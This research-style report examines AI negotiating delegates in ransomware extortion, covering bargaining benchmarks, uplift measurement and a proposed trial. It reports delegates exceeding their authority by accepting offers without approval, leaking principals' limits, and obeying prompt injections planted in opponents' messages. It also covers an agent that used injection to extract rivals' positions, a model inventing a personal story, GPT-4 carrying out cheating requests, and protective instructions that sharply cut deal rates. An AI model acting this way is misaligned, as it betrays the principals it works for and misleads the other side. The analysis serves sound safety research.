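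Whether an agent concedes easily now depends on which language model it runs on. GPT-5 bargained about as well as the students it faced, while Qwen3-Max gave away most of the gains whenever it sold to another company's model. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, the sellers that learned a buyer's priorities and then used them to please the buyer ran on another 2025 Qwen model.

Opening figures still strongly affect newer models. In a study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues that included GPT-5.2, agents that knew the other side's limit conceded towards that side's more extreme opening price. Newer models can also use opening figures to their own advantage. In Liang and Xu's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's first offers would have given it 82 to 92% of the gains.

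Newer models are also still rigid, though less so than older ones. They respond to patience in the right direction but too weakly, and GPT-5.4 nearly always made the same opening offer in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

*E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026) tested eighteen models, including some of the newest to be tested at bargaining. Each ran a simulated online business for a year and bought stock from suppliers. An agent that accepted the supplier's first quote would have kept half of the bargaining range. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81%, and Kimi K2.6, the weakest, kept 60%. None pushed a supplier down to its minimum. Sixteen of the eighteen paid more on repeat purchases from the same honest supplier than they would have if their negotiated prices had come in random order, which suggests that they did not learn to use their earlier prices.

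### People with AI advice

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model improves its principal's own result. In the experiment, 243 people played three rounds of Qian and colleagues' chip game in groups of three, with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was an adviser that recommended each move in one round, a coach that commented on the player's plan in another, and a delegate that moved for the player in the third. The order was random, and players could ignore the help at any turn.

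Advice made almost no difference. Groups with an AI adviser achieved 0.6 percentage points more of the possible gains than groups without AI, and groups with an AI coach achieved 2.6 points more. Chance could easily explain both differences. Groups that could delegate to the AI achieved 8.4 points more than groups without it. This result is suggestive, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help at once.

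Zhu and colleagues blame what they call a human filter. In the adviser rounds, accepted trades that began with the model's suggestions created more joint value than trades players devised themselves, but players often changed or ignored the suggestions. This explanation is plausible, though players chose when to ask for help and may have asked when good trades were easier to find. They also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model used about ten of them. A firm with three days to answer an extorter has much more time to consider advice.

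The 8.4-point gain from delegation is also suspiciously large, and some of it may be due to chance. Groups of only AI agents had achieved just about 6 points more than groups of people, and many players in this study never used the delegate to make a proposal. The comparison with unaided people comes from Qian and colleagues' earlier work, so the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to play without AI.

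Everyone in a group had the same help, so the experiment cannot show whether a player with a model gains at the expense of one without. In the delegate rounds, players who made their own proposals also created better trades. That would help business partners more than the two sides in a ransom negotiation, which offers few trades that make both sides better off.

When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser and 19% picked the delegate. A frightened manager might well choose the adviser too, but on this evidence could gain little from it. Nobody seems to have run a trial of AI advice for people on either side of a hostile negotiation.

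### Hostile bargaining

A few tests include a hostile opponent. *TERMS-Bench* put 13 models through 1,800 price negotiations each against a simulated opponent whose rules the researchers knew exactly. In one version, the opponent bargained hard and used pressuring language. Because every model faced the same rules, a poor result reflects the model rather than a tougher opponent. Across all versions, the strongest models reached a deal almost every time one was possible but differed in how much of the bargaining range they kept. Even the most hostile opponent could threaten only to end the talks.

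Oesterheld and colleagues included real threats in their tests of surrogate goals. In one scenario, an airline threatens an airport during talks over landing fees, and the researchers could make the airline's tone calm or aggressive. But the model only decided whether to give in and did not bargain over a price. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), AI agents that refused to approve something under threat from another agent usually named the threat and dismissed it as irrelevant, but they were not negotiating.

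Few of these tests required a model to weigh a serious loss against a bad price, which limits what the results show about ransom negotiations. A failed house sale leaves the buyer and seller where they started, but if ransom talks fail, the extorter can publish the files, and it can make that prospect look worse while the talks continue.

Nobody in these tests was afraid either, since the students in *PieArena* had little to lose and a copy of a model has nothing to lose. The tests may understate how much a model would help a victim, because they don't measure a calm delegate's advantage over a panicking manager. They may also understate what an extorter's model would achieve against that manager.

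The tests also assume that both sides keep their word, so an agent that agrees on a price for a chair gets the chair. A firm that pays someone to stay silent has no such guarantee. A model could score very well on these benchmarks without accounting for the risk that the other side won't deliver.

The buyers and sellers in most of these tests wanted a deal, and researchers generally count reaching one as success. In *E-Commerce Bench*, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. By contrast, most of the ransomware victims in Meurs and colleagues' data did not pay. A delegate that has learned to reach a deal in nearly every negotiation could be a poor choice for a firm that should walk away.

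Some tests check whether a model walks away when no deal is possible. *TERMS-Bench* includes negotiations in which no price suits both sides, and counts an agreement there as a mistake. *PieArena* dropped models that failed to walk away from an impossible deal before choosing its final 13, so its results reveal little about how common that failure is. But a firm may also refuse a price it could accept because it does not want to fund the next attack, and a delegate that carried out that decision would lose points on all of these benchmarks.

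## Whether the model serves the side that sent it

A skilled negotiator is of little use if it gives away its principal's secrets. Economists call this kind of risk the agency problem, which arises when an agent acts for a principal who cannot check everything the agent does. The agent may not know what the principal wants, may have its own aims, may let a secret slip, or may end up working for the other side.

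Some of these conflicts exist before the talks begin. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may serve alongside its user's. In a ransom negotiation, the firm's insurer could be one. Suppose it supplies the delegate, and its policy covers the ransom but not the harm from publication. The firm would rather settle for $200,000 than have its files published, but the insurer would save money if the talks failed.

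### A negotiator who worked for both sides

In July 2026 a US federal court sentenced Angelo Martino, a former ransomware negotiator, to 70 months in prison for conspiring with the criminals he was meant to bargain against. His employer, DigitalMint, had assigned him to negotiate for five victims of the ransomware group BlackCat. From April 2023 he told the attackers his clients' insurance policy limits and internal negotiating positions, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. BlackCat paid him for this, and authorities have seized $10 million of his assets.

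All five clients paid ransoms, which totaled $75.3 million. According to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*, a nonprofit paid nearly $26.8 million, a financial services company nearly $25.7 million and a hospitality company almost $16.5 million. The other two paid $6.1 million and $213,000.

Martino privately told a BlackCat member to keep refusing one client's offers until he found out the most it would pay. In the chat that DigitalMint and the hospitality company could read, he pleaded hardship and offered $1 million. His accomplice replied that the group knew how much the company could pay and knew about its insurers. We don't know what the five clients would have paid with an honest negotiator, so the leaks account for an unknown part of the $75.3 million.

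DigitalMint says it ran background checks and that Martino hid his conduct. The company dismissed him in April 2025, two years after the scheme began, when the Justice Department told it about the investigation.

An extorter can't bribe a language model with a share of the ransom, and a firm that keeps the model's logs can read everything it sent. These are advantages over a human negotiator, but a model may reveal without a bribe the same information that a bribed human would.

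### What a delegate gives away

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as delegates for simulated people in disputes over things like refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. Each model received its principal's limit, instructions on which offers it could accept alone and which it had to ask about, and usually some private facts. The opponent was a program with fixed rules. If the model disclosed the limit, the program offered exactly that amount and did not change its offer.

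Liu based the scoring on the duties that American law imposes on human agents. A model succeeded if it reached the right outcome, which was sometimes no deal, without breaking its limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret.

| Failure | How often, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Told the other side its principal's limit | 2–80% of negotiations |
| Agreed to terms worse than the limit | 1–26% of negotiations |
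| Accepted an offer or shared a document without the required approval | 2–23% of negotiations |
| Gave up information in response to a pretext or a direct question | 2–56% of negotiations that included one |
| Obeyed an instruction planted in the opponent's message | 5–57% of negotiations that included one |

The best model succeeded in 75% of negotiations and the four weakest in 6 to 8%. A simple program that Liu wrote to follow the rules carefully succeeded in 92%, though Liu knew how the test worked when writing it. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach, and a benchmark that counted only deals would have scored those as successes.

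Nearly all the models were better at keeping to the limit than at keeping it secret. Models sometimes leaked it while trying to sound tough. In one negotiation, a broadband company had offered a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145, the customer's real limit. They settled at $145.

Liu estimated the cost of a leak by adding a sentence that stated the principal's limit to the first message from each of two models. Among negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and in which the model had not already leaked the limit, the leak cost the principal about 30% of the gap between the limit and the best obtainable price. If a careful delegate could have got the firm's ransom down to $100,000, a loss of that size would add about $60,000.

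Judging by Miceli-Barone and colleagues' results, Liu's opponent exploited leaks more aggressively than current models do, though a human extorter would probably use the information better than a model, as BlackCat did. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models and mostly ran the others with reasoning switched off, so a firm that paid for a better delegate might see fewer leaks. However, among the models Liu did test, larger ones were not reliably more faithful.

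The firm can best protect its limit by keeping it from the delegate. It could authorise the delegate to settle for up to $60,000 and require a person's approval for anything higher. If the delegate then revealed the $60,000 figure, the extorter would learn something, but much less than if it had learned the real limit of $300,000. This would slow the negotiation, since a person would have to answer each request for approval.

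Restricting what the delegate can write might also help. When Liang and Xu limited their agents to numerical offers, GPT-5-mini buyers got 51% of the gains instead of 42%. But two Gemini models did worse as buyers under this limit, so the effect seems to depend on the model. A ransom victim also needs words to ask for proof and arrange a test decryption, though it could keep those messages separate from the price negotiation.

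### Confident opponents and planted instructions

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), by Bojie Li and Noah Shi, treats giving in to pressure as a separate failure from leaking secrets. An agent that keeps every secret can still drop its principal's position because the other side issues an ultimatum, invents a deadline or keeps repeating itself.

In Liu's tests, false deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect on how often the models succeeded. Stonewalling had a larger effect, with an average success rate of 29% across all stonewalling opponents, compared with 38% against a cooperative one. When a company or other institution called its offer final and denied that any appeal was possible, an appeal was always available, but the models tried it only 56% of the time. An extorter's "final" price may also be negotiable, but a delegate that accepts it as final won't try to lower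 it.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) traces such failures to habits that make a model a good assistant, including openness, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus. This explanation fits how the sellers behaved in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment.

An opponent can plant instructions in its messages, a tactic called prompt injection, which exploits a weakness that human negotiators don't have. A language model receives its principal's instructions and the opponent's messages both as text, and it can mistake an order from the opponent for one from its principal. Of the tactics in Liu's tests that changed only the opponent's wording, prompt injection did the most damage on average, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. For nine of the 17 models, however, some other form of pressure was more effective.

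Vaccaro and colleagues describe an agent in the MIT-led competition that used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their positions. It was among the agents that claimed the most value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which hurt its overall standing because the competition rewarded satisfaction. An extorter would have less reason to care whether the other side was satisfied. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test the tactic systematically, so the competition does not show how often it works. They also note that the agent with the most points in the multi-issue negotiations had instructions to hide its reasoning from opponents, which is some evidence that an agent can have defences and still do well.

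An extorter's chatbot has the same weakness, because a victim's negotiator might get it to reveal the lowest price it is allowed to accept. An extorter can avoid this by giving the chatbot one fixed price and no authority to change it.

Liu tried several remedies on a single model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of its duties made no clear difference. Protective instructions from Li and Shi reduced breaches, but they also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, and the success rate fell by 7 points. A separate program blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements but did nothing about leaks, because it did not read the messages. Leaks are the worse problem for a ransom victim, because the firm cannot take back a number once the extorter has seen it. The firm can still refuse to pay a price that its delegate had no right to accept, since no court will enforce it, though refusing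 may anger the extorter.

### Who writes the instructions, and for which model

Even a faithful delegate can only follow the instructions it has. If a firm tells its delegate to settle cheaply but keep the files private, without saying how much it would pay for privacy, a delegate that paid $290,000 could reasonably be said to have followed its instructions.

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) examined how much an agent's results depend on the person who instructs it. People in an experimental marketplace wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, and the study compared the agents' negotiations with negotiations between people. Results varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though everyone used the same model. Who had written an agent's instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. The writers' personality and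 gender helped to predict the results, although the agents had no information about either, and some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". A manager writing her first instructions during a ransomware attack has had little chance to develop it, but an extorter who uses the same delegate against dozens of victims can revise the instructions after each one.

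The choice of model matters too. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a week-long market in which agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. A Claude model interviewed each person, and the agents then bargained without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent to either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

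For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

People barely noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people could compare four sets of results, but a ransom victim sees only one, and Martino's clients had no honest negotiation to compare with theirs.

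Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the discount factors in the agents' instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the gains, though both sides knew those figures. A firm should probably focus more on the numbers it gives a delegate than on the tone of its instructions.

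Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and that of Imas and colleagues. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their own instructions, whereas in Project Deal a model interviewed each person about what they wanted. The interviews may explain part of the tension, because they could have helped people who would have written bad instructions.

The interviews lasted less than ten minutes and left gaps. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another told a fellow agent that it had been busy moving into a new home, which Anthropic thinks the model made up. The invention was harmless in an office market, but a delegate that invented a recent funding round while talking to an extorter could lead the extorter to demand more.

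### Threats people would not make themselves

Delegation may also change what principals ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. People cheated more when they could delegate the reporting without spelling out the cheating. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each roll. The figure fell to about 50% among those who chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% among those who only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

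Written instructions to a language model, which are closer to how an extorter would use one, led to less cheating than the dial. About a quarter of people asked for some dishonesty, and in the die-roll task they asked for no more from a machine than from a human agent. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests to cheat fully, while human agents, who earned a bonus for following instructions, carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, in which hiding income took money from the Red Cross, GPT-4 carried out 61% and human agents 26%. The models tested are old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

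Nobody in these experiments threatened anyone. But someone who could never write to a stranger and threaten to expose their illness might plausibly tell a delegate to get as much money as it can, and not look closely at how. This probably matters least for professional extorters, who have already overcome any such reluctance. It could matter more for a first-time criminal, or for a landlord or former business partner in a bitter but lawful dispute. If people do delegate in this way, there would be more threats, even if each one earned no more than before.

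A human agent can provide the same moral distance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people dividing money tended to choose agents who would give the least away. The paper itself found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents, so delegating to a machine does not always make people more selfish. But a model is more obedient than a human agent, so an extorter who wants to send an especially cruel message no longer has to find a person willing to write it.

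Victims might also benefit from some distance. A manager who would struggle to tell an extorter that the firm has only $100,000 could let a delegate say it.

### Whose mistakes cost more

Suppose that each side's delegate has a 10% chance of revealing its principal's limit, and that the other side takes full advantage. Without a leak, the two sides settle at $160,000. A leak by the firm's delegate raises the ransom to nearly $300,000, and a leak by the extorter's lowers it to just over $20,000. Each side's expected loss from its own delegate's leaks is about $14,000, but the firm negotiates only once and has a 10% chance of losing $140,000. An extorter that settled with 50 such firms would collect about $7.3 million instead of $8 million, and could treat the difference as a routine expense.

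Whether that cost is worth paying depends on the victim's size. If a quarter of firms like this one pay, leaks would cost the extorter about $3,500 per firm attacked, so a person who never leaked and whose time cost $1,500 would be the better choice. Among the small businesses in the earlier example, where 12% pay an average of $8,000, the same leaks would cost less than $100 per victim, and a model would save nearly $1,500 in labour. An extorter therefore has good reason to use an unreliable delegate on small victims and keep its people for large ones. A small business, however, may be able to afford only a model as its negotiator.

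Spreading the risk works only if the errors are random. If a response company found a way to make a group's chatbot reveal the group's minimum, it could use the same method for every client until the group noticed. Insurers and response companies can also spread their own delegates' errors across many cases, but that does little for the client who pays the extra $140,000.

Mistakes that end the talks hurt the victim more than the extorter. If a delegate offends the extorter so much that it walks away, the extorter sells the files for $20,000 and moves on to another firm, while the victim faces publication. The extorter's worst outcome is that its own delegate reveals its identity, since arrest would end its income from every victim. It can reduce that risk by keeping identifying details from the model, just as the firm can withhold its limit. But logs remain a danger, as the Aur0ra gang found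 when it left its chats with an AI agent on an open server.

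## Negotiation uplift and how to measure it

Negotiation uplift is how much access to a model changes a user's bargaining results, relative to what they would have achieved with the help they would otherwise have had. The same model can produce a gain or a loss, depending on that other help. A model that sometimes leaks the user's limit may still be worth using if the user would have done worse without it.

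### Uplift compared with what

The delegate that settled at $160,000 in the earlier example cost the firm $50,000 compared with its insurer's negotiator. But suppose the firm's manager would have settled at $200,000 on her own and at $180,000 after an evening of web searches. The delegate's uplift is then $40,000 compared with no help and $20,000 compared with web search.

Extorters' baselines vary just as much. One who has never negotiated a ransom might gain a great deal from a model's advice. A group like LockBit, whose negotiators already follow a playbook, might save some working hours but get the same ransoms as before. An experiment on inexperienced students would be weak evidence about such a group.

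Researchers often leave the baseline vague. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that leading organisations define uplift in contradictory ways. RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute asks how bad actors could use AI, and OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next. The guidelines recommend that researchers specify the people, the task, the kind of access, the alternative and the period for every result. For example, they might report that a model adviser cut the ransom by 5% of the bargaining range compared with web search, among online workers playing victims for one week in October.

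Uplift also differs from raw capability. GPT-5 took about 60% of the gains when negotiating against business students in *PieArena*, but it would give no uplift to someone who could take 60% unaided. Observed misuse doesn't measure uplift either. Anthropic's report of a criminal who used Claude against 17 organisations shows that the criminal found it useful, but not how much he would have collected without it.

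Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people using conventional tools. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. That threshold might suit weapons research, but it fits bargaining poorly because an extorter who already takes half of the range can at most double that share, and one who already gets a quarter of victims to pay can at most quadruple that rate. The ratio also becomes infinite if people achieve nothing without AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new and dangerous ability. By that rule, a novice who collected a first ransom of $500 with AI would rank above a gang that used AI to double its income. For negotiation, it is safer to also report the change in dollars or in points of the range.

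### What the extorter takes and what victims lose

An extorter's expected take is

victims reached × share who pay × average payment − costs

Suppose an extorter attacks 100 firms and a quarter of them pay an average of $160,000, for a total of $4 million. With a model, the average payment rises by 20% to $192,000, but only 20% of firms pay. Revenue before costs therefore falls by 4% to $3.84 million. A study that compared only the ransoms paid would report a 20% uplift. At the higher average payment, the extorter brings in more than before only if more than 20.8% of firms pay.

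If the extorter also sells each refusing firm's files for $20,000, the fall is only about 1%, because it loses less when a firm refuses. If the model did not change the price or the payment rate but saved enough labour for the extorter to attack 120 firms instead of 100, revenue would rise by 20%. An experiment with a fixed number of negotiations cannot measure that increase, but researchers can record the minutes of human time each negotiation took, which helps to predict which victims would be worth haggling with.

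Harm does not necessarily fall when the attackers' total take does. In the example, victims together pay $160,000 less, but five more firms have their files published. The ransom may also be a small part of the cost. Meurs and colleagues cite a study of public incidents in which ransomware cost victims more than $1 million on average, and note that such estimates omit emotional stress. In one of their own cases, a company paid about €10,000 and the attackers then demanded roughly €1.3 million more, saying the price was per server. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Another company settled for €300,000 within two hours, waited two more days for a working key and was down for nine days in all.

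Bargaining can also continue after payment. One manufacturer paid but received only one of the three keys it needed. It persuaded the attacker to send the other two by stressing that failing to deliver them would damage the attacker's reputation. A trial that ended once the price was agreed would miss both this success and the €1.3 million demand.

Distress needs its own measure, because an extorter's model that terrifies a manager into weeks of sleeplessness has harmed her even if she never pays. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. Researchers could ask participants how anxious they felt straight after the negotiation and again some days later, and have people rate the messages for intimidation.

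### A possible trial

One way to test negotiation uplift under threat would be to scale the ransom example down by a factor of ten thousand. One participant, the owner, earns $30 for an hour's work. Another, the holder, can wipe out those earnings and receive $2 for doing so. They have half an hour to agree by text on what the owner will pay the holder not to. If they care only about money, any payment between $2 and $30 leaves both better off, a range of $28.

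Some owners could have a private "backup" that would restore $25 of the $30. They would have only $5 to lose, so they would have good reason to refuse most demands, as firms with working backups do. The holder would not know whether an owner had a backup, but the researchers would know both limits in every pair.

The researchers would assign each pair at random to one of five arms:

| Arm | Holder's help | Owner's help |
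|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Web search without AI | Web search without AI |
| Advised holder | Model adviser | Web search without AI |
| Delegating holder | Model delegate | Web search without AI |
| Advised owner | Web search without AI | Model adviser |
| Models on both sides | Model delegate | Model adviser |

Comparing the last arm with the delegating-holder arm would show how much an adviser protects the owner from a holder who uses a model. Vaccaro and colleagues also want every uplift study to test the AI alone, to see whether the person contributes anything. The delegate arms come close to this if the person supplies only a limit. A smaller sixth arm could give the holder a written playbook or a professional's help, which are the relevant baselines for established groups.

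The pair has to be the unit of analysis, because two people in the same negotiation produce one price. Participants will know whether they have a model, and their expectations of it may affect how they bargain. But the researchers can avoid telling the other side, which matters because people offer worse terms to an opponent they believe to be AI. A computer can work out the payments. The people who rate messages for intimidation should not know which arm a message came from, though some will probably recognise a model's prose.

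Ethics limits how frightening the trial can be. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so their participants risked only small bonuses and had to pass a quiz on a debriefing at the end. In a trial of threats, participants should agree beforehand that they may lose the $30. Holders should be able to threaten only that money, with software blocking messages about anything else. Anyone should be able to leave and still receive a basic payment for their time. Recent victims of extortion should not take part, and an independent committee would have to approve the plan.

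### How many negotiations it would take

Two groups of negotiations will differ a little by chance even if the model does nothing. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a real effect. To compare averages, the number of negotiations needed in each arm is about

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × (*σ* / *d*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the results, *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and 7.85 follows from the 5% and the 80%. If the share of the range has a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want to detect a change of 5 points, they need about 400 negotiations per arm.

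For a change in the share of victims who pay, from *p* to *q*, the number is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 negotiations per arm.

Some researchers want stricter standards. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power, because missing a dangerous model would do more harm than a false alarm. The 2026 guidelines recommend a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims, because early false positives can mislead a young field. The table shows the approximate number of negotiations per arm.

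| False-alarm rate | Power | 5-point change in share of range | Payment rises from 20% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 400 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 95% | 650 | 1,800 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 670 | 1,850 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 1,000 | 2,750 |

Even these numbers may be too low for the result that matters most to an extorter, the average gain across all victims. The main comparison should include every negotiation and count a refusal as no gain, because the model may change who pays, which would make a comparison of payers alone misleading. Suppose a quarter of victims pay, and the extorter takes half of the range from them on average. Its average over all victims is then 12.5% of the range, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Detecting a 20% increase in that average would take about 1,600 negotiations per arm. Detecting a 4% fall would take about 39,000 per arm, more than any realistic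 trial could include.

Existing studies are much smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies of uplift from language models. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. At the median size, with 55 negotiations in each of two arms, the trial above could reliably detect only changes of about 13 points or more. *PieArena*, which Zhu and colleagues did not design to measure uplift, recorded 89 completed sessions between students and models in its property exercise and 55 in its hiring exercise.

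Five arms of 1,100 pairs would need 11,000 people and up to $165,000 in bonuses, on top of basic pay. A large developer could afford that occasionally, but hardly for every new model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests also using such studies to learn how uplift arises and how different people work with an AI system. For example, watching 50 people ignore good advice could explain a null result, whereas a thousand unexamined negotiations would only confirm it. But watching 50 people could not show whether payments had risen by five points.

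### What could make the result misleading

Replacing the human victims with models would save most of the money, but Akbulut and colleagues found that the tested model used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated participants behave differently from people. Simulated victims could help researchers decide which models to test on people, but researchers shouldn't treat their payment rate as a forecast of the human rate.

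If a model refuses to help the holder, the trial will find no uplift even if the model is able to provide it, and a criminal might use a different model or get around the refusal. Refusals can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began to refuse more often after an update that left its name unchanged. A developer could test the public model alongside a version trained without refusals, under tight security, and keep both fixed throughout. Results from the public model would show how much help an ordinary user can get, while results from the other version would be closer to what a determined criminal might eventually get.

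Participants who can lose only $30 will be less afraid than real victims, so the trial, like the existing tests, would probably understate the effects of intimidation and of a calm delegate. The holders are also not criminals, so some will feel guilty and ask for little. A model delegate without that guilt could then appear to bargain better than it really does.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks before applying them to a dangerous one. For threats, debt collection might serve as a check, because lenders know exactly how much each borrower repaid. If the models that did best in the $30 game also collected the most debt, the game's results would be more credible evidence about extortion, though still not proof.

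It is getting harder to find a baseline of people working without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that people in a control group can use a chatbot after hours. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops. Some people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed letting participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they cheated. But soon few people may be used to working without AI. In a February 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, quoted in the forum post *Cyborg evals*, 30% to 50% of software developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

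The post proposes comparing people who use the newest model with people who use the current one. This is practical, but it can miss a large cumulative change. If each new model adds 3 points to the extorter's share, five generations add 15, but each study can measure only a 3-point change, and detecting it takes about 1,100 negotiations per arm. Keeping one arm on an old model, or without AI for as long as possible, would help track the total.

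Results also go out of date when the model stays the same, because users get better at working with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model to earlier trials, using it to predict a new language model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial only when the prediction is worrying. This can't be done for extortion, because there are no earlier trials.

### What developers and public bodies test now

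Developers concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), they mainly use automated tests, expert attempts to elicit harmful help, and human uplift trials. Even the trials on weapons tend to be small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that include laboratory trials with eight and ten participants, and one computer-based study in which 57 novices became about four times as accurate with AI.

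Evaluations of manipulation are the nearest thing to a test of extortion. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to push them one way, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. In one version, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants could commit part of a small bonus.

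The investment task was the only one in which the model persuaded more people to stake their own money, in this case a bonus worth about a dollar. In the policy task, instructions to manipulate raised the share of its messages containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made it no more persuasive. Counting an extorter's threats would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring what victims pay. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so the results of a trial on American victims might not apply elsewhere.

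OpenAI has come closer to testing requests for money with MakeMePay, an evaluation it used on several models in 2024 and 2025. One model played a con artist and tried to get a payment from another model that had $100 to spend. The con artist could deceive the other model but had no power to harm it, and no person took part.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules for severe risks, sets an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. Google measures misuse against a baseline without generative AI. The framework's misuse rules mention neither extortion nor negotiation. Its cyber threshold might cover a model that helps with a devastating ransomware attack, but that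 threshold concerns help with the attack, not skill at bargaining afterwards. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 was still the latest in September.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set these for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but so far not for manipulation or cyberattacks. Extortion would fit best under a lower threshold in one of those last two areas, since many mid-sized ransoms can do a lot of damage even if no single one is catastrophic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against the manipulation threshold and includes outside testing, but its tests of misuse safeguards cover only cyberattacks and weapons.

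European rules also approach the problem through manipulation. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise focuses on harmful outcomes. The code, published in July 2025, specifies four risks for providers of the most advanced models to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Extortion is not listed, and although a provider could include it under manipulation, a threat to publish real files need not deceive anyone or distort their reasoning.

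### Whether extortion deserves its own evaluation

Existing tests cover the parts of extortion separately. Cyber evaluations mainly test the attack, manipulation evaluations leave out threats, and negotiation benchmarks usually count a deal as success. A model could pass all three and still help criminals collect more. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's influence in one field did not predict its influence in another, and concluded that developers should test models in the situations where people are likely to use them. Extortion is one of those situations, since criminals already use models for it. A trial of extortion negotiation would be safer than one on biological weapons, because the main result is a sum of money and participants would not need to learn anything dangerous. Insurers could use the same trial to learn whether a model helps victims.

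The first objection to this trial is the scale of the harm. A model that raised Chainalysis's total for ransomware payments in 2025 by 10% would add about $82 million a year. That is a serious crime problem, but far less severe than the mass casualties that safety frameworks were designed to prevent, and money spent on the trial couldn't go toward those risks. Ransom prices and payment rates also depend heavily on whether victims have backups and trust the extorter, and a better negotiator may not change either much. Criminals could also use a published result to choose a model and the role to give it.

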